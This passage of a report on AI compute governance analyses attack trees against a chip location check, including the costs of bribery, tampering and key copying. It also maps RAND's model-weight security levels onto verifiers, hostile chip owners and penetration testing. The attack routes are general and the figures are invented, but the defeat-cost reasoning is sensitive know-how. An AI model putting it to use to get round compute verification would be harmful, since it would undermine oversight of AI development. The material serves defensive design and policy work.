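The wording of the goal determines which branches belong in the tree. If the goal were "operate *n* chips inside the country", the tree would leave out renting and miss an adversary who only wants the computing power.

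For 1,000 chips, buying costs $5 million, renting $6 million and defeating the check $22 million. The OR rule takes the cheapest branch, so the root's value is $5 million. For 10,000 chips, buying costs $50 million and renting $60 million, but defeating the check costs only $40 million, because the adversary spreads the $20 million for development over more chips. Buying and defeating the check cost the same where

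5,000*n* = 20,000,000 + 2,000*n*,

which gives *n* ≈ 6,667. Below that number an adversary who wants to save money buys chips without the check, and above it the adversary attacks the check.

These results depend on the tree being complete. Adding a branch to an OR node can lower the adversary's minimum cost but never raise it, so even if every figure is right, the root gives only an upper bound on what the adversary has to pay. A tree can therefore show that a mechanism is too weak for a given adversary, but it can't prove that the mechanism is strong enough. For example, if the analyst left out the option of bribing an employee of the landmark operator for a flat $5 million, adding that branch would lower the cost for 10,000 chips from $40 million to $5 million.

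To find missing branches, Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add attacks, and repeating this, possibly for several months. Outside review reduces the number of missing branches but can't show that none remain. For a location check, the reviewers should include people who know how chips are sold as well as people who know how they work. RAND's lists of attack vectors can also help them think of attacks. In *Threat modelling*, the UK's Government Digital Service advises its teams to hold attack-tree workshops during design and to keep holding them afterward. Early workshops are useful for governance too, because a missing branch is much easier to deal with before a treaty or regulation has fixed the mechanism.

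### One-off costs and costs per chip

Each attack on Schneier's safe has a single cost because the thief opens the safe once. When the adversary has to repeat an attack on thousands of chips, the analyst should write each leaf's cost as a function of the number of chips. *The Cost of Repetition* (Fruböse and Hetzel, 2026) extends attack trees in this way and shows that the best path for one execution may not be the best for many. In the location-check tree, the best path changes at 6,667 chips.

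They also describe how costs can change with repetition. Breaking into cars costs about the same each time, while lock picking gets cheaper with practice. Operations that require several actors to coordinate can get more expensive as they grow, because more people need training and have to keep each other informed. A supply-chain attack may cost a lot to set up and almost nothing for each further victim. A constant cost of $2,000 per chip is therefore an assumption, since an adversary's technicians might get faster or run out of spare parts.

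The cost per chip can even be zero if all the chips share a secret. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) says that evaluators should generally award no points for repeating an attack if the first attack exposed a master key that all the products share. If the chips in the example relied on one shared secret, defeating the check would cost $20 million for any number of chips. Defeating the check would then be the cheapest branch above 4,000 chips instead of 6,667, and the cost for 10,000 chips would fall from $40 million to $20 million. Giving each chip its own key makes the adversary pay again for every chip.

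The same tree can also show how many chips an adversary could get with a given budget. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) calculates the greatest damage an attacker can do within a budget and treats this as an important measure of a system's security. In the example, $10 million pays for 2,000 chips without the check, but is not enough to finish developing a way to defeat it. With $40 million, the adversary could get 8,000 chips by buying them or 10,000 by defeating the check. This form of the result may be more useful to a regulator, who can compare it directly with the number of lost chips they are willing to tolerate.

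That number may matter more than the cost of each chip. Fruböse and Hetzel also allow damage to rise unevenly with the number of attacks, as when a system with spare parts survives the first few and then fails. Similarly, a few hundred smuggled chips may make little difference to a state that wants to train a large model, but the chips that complete a big enough cluster make a big difference. The analyst should calculate the tree at the number in the adversary statement and at a few numbers above and below it.

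An analyst who gives an OR node the cost of its cheapest branch also assumes that the adversary will use only one branch. Suppose the adversary wants 5,000 chips, but only 3,000 without the check are for sale. Defeating the check would cost $30 million, and so would renting the equivalent of all 5,000 chips. Buying 3,000 chips for $15 million and renting the equivalent of 2,000 more for $12 million would cost $27 million. The analyst has to add that combination as a separate branch, or the node's cost will be $30 million.

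### Hardening one branch

Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the chip so that defeating the check costs $10,000 per chip instead of $2,000.

| Branch | Cost for 10,000 chips before the redesign | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips without the check | $50 million | $50 million |
| Defeat the check | $40 million | $120 million |
| Rent computing power abroad | $60 million | $60 million |
| **Cheapest** | **$40 million** | **$50 million** |

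The cost of defeating the check has tripled, but the adversary's cost has gone up by only a quarter, because it now buys chips without the check. A redesign that raised the cost of defeating the check to $3,000 per chip would also have raised the adversary's cost to $50 million. To make the adversary pay $100 million, all three branches have to cost at least that much. The manufacturer can't achieve this alone, since the other two branches depend on rules for older or rival chips and for cloud companies.

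In Schneier's attack tree for a safe, making the cheapest attack more expensive raises the thief's cost only to that of the next cheapest. In one version, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the thief's cost rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. Schneier drew a similar conclusion about PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. His tree contained many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as recording the user's keystrokes, so the longer key made little difference.

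Attack-defense trees show how attackers and defenders respond to each other. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds nodes for defenses, then nodes for attacks on those defenses, and so on. In its data center example, a guard protects the locks, but the guard carries keys to every room, so an attacker might bribe the guard. The defender then adds cameras to watch the guard. A tree for the location check could show the demand for sample chips as a defense, with flying them back as the counterattack below it.

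*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) assigns costs, without units, to both the attacker's and the defender's actions in such a tree. In its case study, a thief wants money from a bank account. Without any defense, the cheapest attack is at a cash machine and costs the thief 90. If the defender spends 30 on covering the keypad, the thief switches to online banking, at a cost of 150. If the defender also adds authentication by text message, the thief returns to the cash machine and uses a camera to get around the cover, at a cost of 165. An earlier analysis of the same case reported only the 165. The full sequence is more useful to a defender with a limited budget because it shows that the keypad cover accounts for most of the increase in the thief's cost.

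Hardening a single branch can still help. For 100,000 chips, the redesigned check would raise the adversary's cost from $220 million to $500 million, even though the adversary again switches to buying. The benefit can also grow over time. If manufacturers put the check in all new chips, those without it will age and become scarcer, and their price will probably rise.

The defender may also want to move the adversary to a branch where it is easier to catch. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes attack trees, developed by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, for rational attackers who consider an attack's cost, the gain from success, the chance of success, the chance of being caught and the penalty. Suppose that, before the redesign, an adversary who defeats the check for 10,000 chips pays $40 million up front and has a 30% chance of being caught and losing $100 million. The expected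 penalty adds $30 million, bringing the total to $70 million. Buying costs $50 million up front, but with a 5% chance of being caught the total is only $55 million, so this adversary would buy. A state that doesn't mind being caught would still defeat the check for $40 million.

### Testing the figures

Many of the figures in a real tree would be guesses. Black-market prices could help estimate the extra cost of chips without the check, but the cost of defeating a check that nobody has deployed is much harder to estimate. An analyst can see how much each guess matters by giving every figure a range and changing one at a time. The ranges here are also invented.

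| Figure changed | Range | Adversary's cheapest cost for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of a chip without the check | $3,000 to $10,000 | $30 million to $40 million |
| Developing a way to defeat the check | $5 million to $50 million | $25 million to $50 million |
| Applying it to each chip | $500 to $5,000 | $25 million to $50 million |
| Extra cost of renting, per chip | $4,000 to $12,000 | $40 million throughout |
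| All four at once | All lowest to all highest | $10 million to $100 million |

The cost of renting doesn't affect the result anywhere in its range, so the analyst has no reason yet to pay for a better estimate. The two figures for defeating the check matter most, and the analyst might commission a laboratory to test them. If all the ranges are right, an adversary with $5 million can't get 10,000 chips by any branch in the tree, while one with $200 million can by at least one. The analyst should state that the answer for an adversary with $30 million depends on the guesses.

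The last row changes all four figures because changing one at a time can hide combinations that matter. That row is probably too pessimistic at one end and too optimistic at the other, since the figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Software can help with larger trees. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) presents a formal language for asking how much the cheapest attack on a water network would cost if the price of one step changed, or whether any attack costs less than a given amount.

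The figures also depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an excerpt from a handbook on securing servers, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires others, and that they could be very different for a skilled attacker. It recommends modeling as many types of attacker as seem realistic. If a state in the location-check example already had a suitable laboratory, developing a method might cost it $2 million instead of $20 million. Above about 667 chips, defeating the check would then be cheaper than buying. The branches are the same for both adversaries, but each adversary needs its own values.

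Readers can see the guesses in an attack tree. If they doubt the $20 million, they can put in another figure and find out whether the conclusion changes. Someone who simply calls the check infeasible has also guessed what it costs to defeat, but readers can't see that guess. A calculation can still make guesses look scientific, especially if the author publishes the $40 million without the ranges.

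The ranges can be too narrow, particularly if the people who chose them want the mechanism to succeed. Smartcard certification has a procedure for disputing estimates. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators have to justify the values they assign to an attack, and the product's developer can challenge those values before certification. If the evaluators and developer can't agree, the certification body decides. A governance mechanism could use a similar procedure, but its reviewers should also hear from someone who thinks the attack is easier than the evaluators do, because a developer has little reason to make that argument.

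### Keeping the tree readable

A small tree can contain a very large number of attacks. If an attack has ten necessary steps and the adversary can carry out each in four ways, the tree has only 40 leaves but more than a million (4¹⁰) complete attacks. Attackers of real systems can also have several goals. Fruböse and Hetzel describe a security analysis of Germany's electronic patient record that covered five attacker goals, with a tree for each. In the tree for reading a record without authorization, outside attackers such as hackers had seven main paths, which split into further ones.

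Policymakers won't read a tree of that size, and engineers may not notice an error in it. One answer is to draw a summary tree of perhaps a dozen nodes and put the details in separate trees. Schneier designed attack trees to be combined this way. His tree for PGP fits into a larger tree for reading a message on a computer, and the person drawing the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree. In the location-check example, "defeat the check" could likewise be the root of a separate tree that chip engineers maintain.

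The analyst can also remove any step the adversary can't afford. An attack can't cost less than any of its steps, so deleting these steps never removes an affordable attack. Mauw and Oostdijk's results confirm that this pruning gives the same answer however the analyst has drawn the tree. The analyst should still keep the full tree, because the pruned one is valid only for adversaries with that budget or less. *Cyberattack Grammars for Risk/Cost Analysis* (Patten, Mitchell and Call, 2020) instead proposes listing all the attacks on a system with a risk value for each, so that an analyst can calculate how much risk a particular defense removes.

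Splitting up a tree causes problems when the same step appears in more than one part. Kordy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has to open three doors with the same key. An analyst checking whether the attack is possible can treat the three doors as one, but an analyst estimating how long it takes has to count all three. When adding up costs, analysts often make the mistake of counting something twice. If two necessary steps rely on the same bribed employee and the bribe costs $1 million, adding the leaves gives $2 million, which makes the mechanism look stronger than it is. Joining both steps to a single shared node corrects this, but the diagram is then no longer strictly a tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga show that finding the greatest damage within a budget is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. For diagrams that are strictly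 trees, there is a faster method that works from the leaves upwards. For a summary tree with a dozen nodes, it is enough to write out the complete attacks and look for repeated steps.

### How much to publish

A detailed attack tree can help the adversary. In the example, the greatest obstacle to defeating the check is the $20 million cost of developing a method. If someone published a complete method, the next adversary would pay only $2,000 per chip. Defeating the check would then cost less than buying, however many chips the adversary wants. For 1,000 chips, it would cost $2 million instead of $5 million. Small smugglers would benefit most. A state that wants 100,000 chips would also save the $20 million development cost, but it could have paid that anyway.

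In its smartcard rules, ENISA likewise assumes that whoever repeats an attack has the first attacker's full instructions. It calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal organizations may not share what they know. If the instructions are published, others can get them without the first attacker's cooperation.

Keeping the whole tree secret also prevents outsiders from pointing out missing branches, and it would let a company claim that defeating its chip costs $500 million without anyone being able to object. Reviewers need the goal, the branches, the general class of each attack, a range for its cost, and the name of whoever made the estimate, and most of this is harmless to publish. A smuggler would learn little from "An insider at the landmark operator falsifies the timings", but a description of which signals to measure on a particular chip could save months of laboratory work.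 An author can put a detail in a restricted annex if it would noticeably reduce a reader's one-off cost.

Smartcard certification already divides the material in roughly this way. ENISA publishes a general outline of each attack class and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and example ratings. Attack trees suit this arrangement because a public summary tree needs only the root value of each restricted part. Schneier mentioned this as an advantage for national security agencies that want to limit how many people have expertise in attacks.

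The public then has to trust the people who read the annex. It helps if they have no stake in the mechanism and publish their own range for the cost and any disagreements. The arrangement protects less between rival states, because each side will want its own experts to read the annex, and those experts may work for the adversary. The annex can still keep the details from smugglers and other third parties.

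Even a public cost estimate can help an adversary decide where to look first. If reviewers discover an unexpectedly cheap attack, they should tell the manufacturer before they publish the new figure. A delay of a few months may be enough if new firmware can fix the weakness. If it can't, reviewers can publish the lower cost in the tree without describing the method, so that governments don't keep relying on a check that is cheap to defeat.

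## Choosing a security level

A defender has to block every branch of the attack tree that the adversary has the resources to carry out. Designing these defenses takes time and expertise, so engineers have developed ready-made sets of defenses called security levels. A regulator can require a level in one line of a rule, and a company can compare its own defenses with those in that level.

Levels also discourage a company from spending everything on one kind of defense. RAND points out that investing more in stopping malware does not make up for gaps in physical security. Some general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organization define its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable where organizations are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being. It works less well for an AI company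 whose stolen model could harm other people, because two companies may have very different ideas of what robust security requires. However, a company using fixed levels may work through the required measures and overlook a problem specific to its own system.

### What a level measures

Two products can both be "level 3" and have little in common, because each scheme measures something different.

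Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which measure how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. At EAL1 they mainly test its functions. At EAL4 they also study its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer must describe the design in formal mathematics. The product must also resist stronger attackers at higher levels, from Enhanced-Basic attack potential at EAL4 to Moderate at EAL5 and High at EAL6 and EAL7. Manufacturers can raise a single requirement without moving to a higher level, and smartcard makers often combine EAL4 or EAL5 with resistance to High attack potential.

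An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) doesn't specify which threats the evaluators considered. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 under a specification that assumed non-hostile, well-managed users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but buyers could learn little from it about how well the system would resist professional hackers on the internet.

FIPS 140-3, a US standard from 2019, covers cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and encrypt data. Its four levels are mostly lists of features. A level 2 module must show when someone has tampered with it, for example through a seal or coating. A level 3 module must also erase its secrets when someone opens its cover, and a level 4 module must detect intrusion from any direction and cope with abnormal voltage and temperature. A laboratory can check for these features without deciding who might attack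 the module, so the standard doesn't specify how skilled or well funded an attacker a level 3 module should withstand.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power plants, comes closest to an adversary statement. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. At level 3 the attackers have sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation, and at level 4 they have extensive resources and high motivation. The standards don't define these terms in dollars, so engineers can still disagree about whether $1 million counts as moderate resources. They usefully distinguish between the level an owner is aiming for, the level a product can reach when configured properly, and the level the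 installed system has achieved.

A level can also depend on the harm a failure would do. In a draft on securing predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the system is of "moderate impact" and that its owner has already put in place the controls for that category. This rating is based on the consequences of a break-in and does not specify whether the attacker is an amateur or an intelligence agency.

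From a FIPS level, a designer could learn whether the chip in a location check erases its key when someone opens it. From an EAL, the designer could learn how closely evaluators had looked for mistakes in the design. Neither would show whether the reseller or the state-backed buyer could defeat the check. IEC 62443 does rank attackers, but its levels are for factories and power plants. Its levels and RAND's are both abbreviated SL, so a proposal that requires "SL3" should specify which scale it means.

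### How RAND derived its levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights started with a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. The study listed an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. It included a few others because several experts testified that states had carried them out in secret.

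The experts then helped score the feasibility of each attack, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of the five operational capacities. Each score is for an attack on an average technology company that has only commonly available security, plus the particular defense the attack is aimed at, if there is one. The score for each category represents the attacker in it who is best at that attack.

A defense belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score more than 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. The table applies this rule to three attacks on a location check, using invented scores.

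| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defense first required at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the register of chips with a leaked password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribe a technician who runs the landmark servers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Alter a landmark server before delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

Because of the threshold, small differences of opinion can change which defenses a security level requires. If the experts gave OC3 attackers a 2 for altering a server, the defense would move from SL4 to SL3, and every operator aiming for SL3 would have to inspect its deliveries more carefully. RAND's published scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely on some attacks, including side-channel attacks. A score of 2 might mean that everyone thought an attack difficult, or that most thought it impossible and a few thought it easy.

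The rule was also only a starting point. RAND adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defenses in case one fails. The resulting levels are below, with a few of the measures at each.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; logs of access to sensitive data; basic security training |
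| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers; guarded data centers; mandatory reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software; an insider-threat program; searches for hidden devices; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; TEEs to protect weights in use; occasional integrity tests of employees; four independent layers |
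| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as likely to thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about basic questions at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A proposal that requires SL4 therefore relies on weaker evidence than one that requires SL2, even though SL4 defenses are stronger.

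### How others have used the levels

In 2024 RAND described its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two projects have since turned parts of them into detailed requirements, both based on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND expects that a company could introduce these controls in stages within six to twelve months.

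In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) started from the highest security level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. After an update on June 4, 2026, the standard contained 43 controls in ten families.

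SL5 is harder to meet than SL3, although its draft lists only 43 measures, compared with 262 for SL3. The draft covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features, for example, take years to develop and that an AI company has to approach the chip maker during the chip's design. They also leave important questions open, including whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

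In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says companies could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the newer one concerns data centers that only run already trained models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for purposes such as national security and emergency response, and for pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim rests on an engineering argument and hasn't yet been tested by an attack on a working facility.

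Defenses also depend on the asset, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found when they extended the security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better. They list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its model weights and ISL2 for its insights. It would still need to protect the weights adequately before adding protection for insights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

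A limit on outgoing data shows why the same defenses can't protect both model weights and research insights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes per second. Copying them out would take about 6.3 years. A 10-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would take one second, and a researcher could also explain the method in conversation. The insight levels therefore rely on compartmentalization, dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know a complete method. At ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which might require government support.

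Regulators and AI companies have also started naming the attackers they want to defend against. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies with the most capable models to set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their defenses should withstand. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company can therefore leave out states if it doesn't expect one to attack it.

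The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set a standard for its most capable models at the time that covered criminal groups and most insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs aimed specifically at Anthropic. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these exclusions may differ in later versions.

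Voluntary security levels may become harder to avoid. NIST has drafted SP 800-239, guidance on securing AI data centers, and took comments until September 25, 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. The draft divides responsibility among data center operators, their tenants and model owners. This division is useful for governance because a cheating tenant and a cheating operator can do different things.

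### Choosing a level for the location check

Choosing a security level starts with the adversary statement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organization would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. The designer of the location check can ask the same question about the parts that the verifier controls, such as the landmark servers and the register of chips. Their operator, much like an AI company, owns the equipment and wants to keep others out.

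The reseller in the earlier example has $100,000 and one network technician, which puts it between OC2 and OC3. SL2 looks about right for the technician, but $100,000 could pay for a sizable bribe, and SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders. The reseller has no contacts at the landmark operator yet, but that could change. SL2 with some measures from SL3, such as requiring two employees to approve changes to the register, would be a sensible choice. RAND intends its levels as a starting point for security teams to adapt, so the designer can mix them as long as they write down what was left out.

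The state-backed buyer is an OC4 adversary, so the landmark operator would need SL4. Suppose the law requires location checks to start in nine months. If RAND's estimate for protecting weights also holds for landmark servers, the operator would reach SL3 at best by then. RAND generally advises organizations to put one level properly in place before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time. The operator might therefore order specialized hardware for SL4 while it finishes SL3.

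During that period the designer has to state what remains unprotected. A useful statement would be: "Until the operator reaches SL4, we do not expect the landmarks to withstand a state operation with a $10 million budget. The verifier will rely on random demands for sample chips." Officials could then decide to hold back the largest export licenses for a year. If the designer had written only that the landmarks "meet SL3", officials might not have realized they had a decision to make.

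SL5 is the level that matches an OC5 adversary, but a landmark server can't reach that level because it has to exchange signals with chips over a network. RAND did not think in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The operator could keep the register's master copy offline, but not the timing equipment. Anyone who needs a location check to withstand a top-priority state operation should therefore combine it with something that doesn't depend on the landmarks, such as inspection.

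Higher levels restrict how a company works, as well as requiring more equipment and guards. Thiergart and colleagues require each group of machines with direct access to protected weights to be in a single building, and require large transfers between such groups to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible. A company might accept such a restriction for a model that could transform AI research, but probably not for a location report. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would badly damage productivity, collaboration and culture.

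The asset may not fit the levels either. RAND's 2024 study covers theft but not attacks on a model's integrity or availability. The landmark operator is far more concerned about someone changing yesterday's timings than about a thief reading them. SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data works well for terabytes of weights but does almost nothing here, because a false report may be only a few hundred bytes long. Controls on who can change the software and the register matter more. For each measure it borrows, the operator should ask whether the measure prevents copying, alteration or both.

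### Applying the levels to a hostile owner

The security levels transfer much less well to the chips themselves, which are on the adversary's premises. RAND lists seven kinds of unauthorized physical access, including placing a hidden device, evading the door controls, breaking in with weapons and taking over the site with soldiers. An owner doesn't need any of these four to reach its own chips. Of the seven, it only has to penetrate the physical security of the hardware, so security depends almost entirely on how well the chip resists someone who can take it apart.

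Guards, background checks and monitoring can work against the verifier, because the guards report to the party that wants to cheat. A rule that two people must approve every sensitive operation is a good defense against one corrupt employee, but not against a company whose managers tell both employees to approve. For the rule to be effective in AI governance, one of the two must work for the verifier, and the system must block the operation without that person's key.

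Independent layers of security give less protection against an adversary who controls some of them. If an outsider has a 10% chance of getting through each of four independent layers, the chance of getting through all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the owner runs three of the layers and can switch them off, only the fourth remains, and the owner's chance of getting through is 10%. A treaty that required "four independent layers" would have to specify who controls each one.

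The part of SL5 that transfers best is its assumption that the rest of the computer is untrustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect their memory, their keys and the traffic between chips even if an attacker controls their server. A chip with these features could also keep secrets from the server's owner. But current products fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the server's main processor for some of this protection, and the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks.

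In an SL5 facility, the protected chips run only code that the AI company has authorized with a digital signature. This stops an intruder from running a program that copies the weights, but the company can still sign a program that trains a forbidden model. To prevent that, a verifier would have to hold a signing key too, and the company may well regard that key as a back door.

For a module that stores a chip's identity key, FIPS 140-3 may be more useful than RAND's levels. A level 3 module can erase its key when someone opens it, so after a break-in the chip would fail to reply and officials could investigate. But the owner of 10,000 chips can practice break-ins on a few hundred of them and blame the missing replies on hardware failures. The designer therefore has to decide how many failures are normal and what happens when an owner reports more.

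RAND's framework includes one situation that resembles a hostile owner. Among the places where weights need protection, it lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organization runs the model on its own machines. The AI company has to keep the weights secret from the customer who holds those machines. A designer looking for precedents should start with defenses for this case, since those defenses can't assume that the people who control the building are trustworthy.

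Strong security for the owner can also make verification harder. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, so its chips couldn't respond to a landmark on the public internet. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielding against stray radio signals and special power equipment that prevents anyone from learning secrets from the power line. A verifier trying to classify workloads from outside by their power use would lose much of that signal. Two governments could reasonably want both SL5 for the models and outside checks on the computing. They would then have to put the verifier's sensors inside the shielded area. Security staff on both sides would dislike this, so the designers should raise it before construction begins.

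### Checklists and tests

A company can have all 262 controls in RAND's SL3 proposal and still have its model weights stolen, because somebody configured a control badly or the attackers knew a method that the list doesn't cover. RAND describes its measures as the estimated minimum for each level, so a company that lacks many of them probably hasn't reached the level, but having them all doesn't prove that it has.

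Who checks the list also matters. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its buildings. This is workable for a company that wants to protect its models, because it would be deceiving only itself if it accredited an insecure building. If the same company were the prover in a treaty, its own officer would be certifying that it hadn't left itself a way to cheat.

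RAND makes testing part of its higher levels. SL3 includes attacks by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code, and SL4 adds attempts to steal the weights, both by hand and automatically. But a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing penetration testing" even if the testers broke in every time that year. A verifier should ask what the result was, what the testers were allowed to try, how much time and money they had, and whether the company has changed the system since.

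If one team tries to break in and fails, that is weak evidence of security, because a similar team could still easily have a 50% chance of success. If ten equally capable teams try independently and all fail, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that bound to below 10% would take 29 failed attempts. Few companies will pay for 29 expert teams, so a claim that a system is 99% secure is usually based on judgment.

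The teams also have to resemble the adversary. Six people with $300,000 and three months can fairly imitate an OC3 attacker. Their failure is weak evidence about an OC4 operation, which has 100 people and a year, and nobody will spend $1 billion to imitate an OC5 attacker. The company can make up for some of the difference by giving testers a head start, such as an employee's account, the full design documents or a chip with its outer protection already removed. If they still fail, a verifier has some reason to think that a stronger attacker starting from outside would have trouble too.

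For chips in the hands of a hostile owner, this kind of test should be standard. The testers should get several hundred chips, a laboratory and permission to destroy any of the chips, because the owner will have all of these. They should also have to repeat the attack on a second batch, so that the verifier learns how much effort each additional chip takes as well as the first. A laboratory might break one chip in three months and need another week for each of the next ten. That chip would not be tamper-proof, but at a week per chip it could still stop someone who needs 10,000.

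## Turning the threat model into a feasibility verdict

A feasibility verdict is a judgment of whether a specific mechanism can do its job against a stated adversary by a stated date. It is based on the adversary statement, the attack tree and the tests of the defenses. A usable verdict also states the scale of the cheating and the risk that remains.

For the location check and the reseller described earlier, a verdict might read: "From June 2027, officials will learn from the location check within a month if a reseller with $100,000 moves 2,000 chips out of Malaysia. We expect to miss about one such shipment in ten, mainly because officials sometimes follow up missing replies too late." For the state-backed buyer, it might read: "In June 2027, the location check will not reliably expose a buyer with $10 million who runs 10,000 chips in China, because one bribed employee of the landmark operator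 could cover for all of them. Until the operator reaches SL4, we will rely on random demands for sample chips." The one-in-ten risk and the dates are invented, but an official could act on either verdict, which they could not do if told only that location checks are feasible.

The verdict should include the scale because the adversary's best attack can change with the number of chips, as it did in the cost tree. Stating the remaining risk lets officials decide whether to accept it, and prompts them to ask where the "one in ten" came from.

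### Three standards

People who call a mechanism feasible may mean that cheaters would lose more than they gained, that the verifier would probably detect cheating, or that cheating is impossible. Each of these standards requires different evidence.

To apply the cost standard, an analyst compares the cost of the cheapest attack in the tree with what the adversary stands to gain. If smuggling 10,000 chips would earn $100 million, the mechanism fails if the cheapest attack costs $40 million and passes if it costs $120 million, though someone may later find a cheaper attack. The gain can be as hard to estimate as the cost. A smuggler's profit depends on market prices, but a state may value a military AI model at far more than the price of the chips that trained it. The standard therefore works better for companies than for states.

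The detection standard depends on how much the adversary fears discovery. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for checking rules on large training runs by inspecting chips. Its prover is a "covert adversary", which breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Probable detection is enough to deter such a prover. It would not deter one of CNAS's openly adversarial parties, although it would warn the verifier.

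Detection can also come too late. Shavit points out that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without anybody noticing. To intervene before the run ends, a verifier can look for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size and keep inspecting chips throughout the year, but this takes more inspections.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes close to requiring that tampering be impossible. It proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that checks how they are used. The devices are meant to resist tampering even by states, so that all parties can trust them. Testing can't establish that tampering always fails, because the next team to try might succeed. Physical laws can rule out particular attacks, such as a faster-than-light reply to a location check, but an adversary who has copied the chip's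 key doesn't need that attack. Readers who see an attack described as impossible should therefore check the attack tree for another route to the same goal.

A chip can pass one standard and fail another. If copying a $30,000 chip's key costs $2,000, the chip fails the cost standard. But if inspectors would notice the copying 60% of the time, the licensed cloud company in the earlier example still wouldn't risk it.

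### Rating 20 mechanisms for readiness

In April 2026 Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. The four ratings are based on technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale of how close a technology is to routine use. Several mechanisms have more than one rating because some versions are further along than others.

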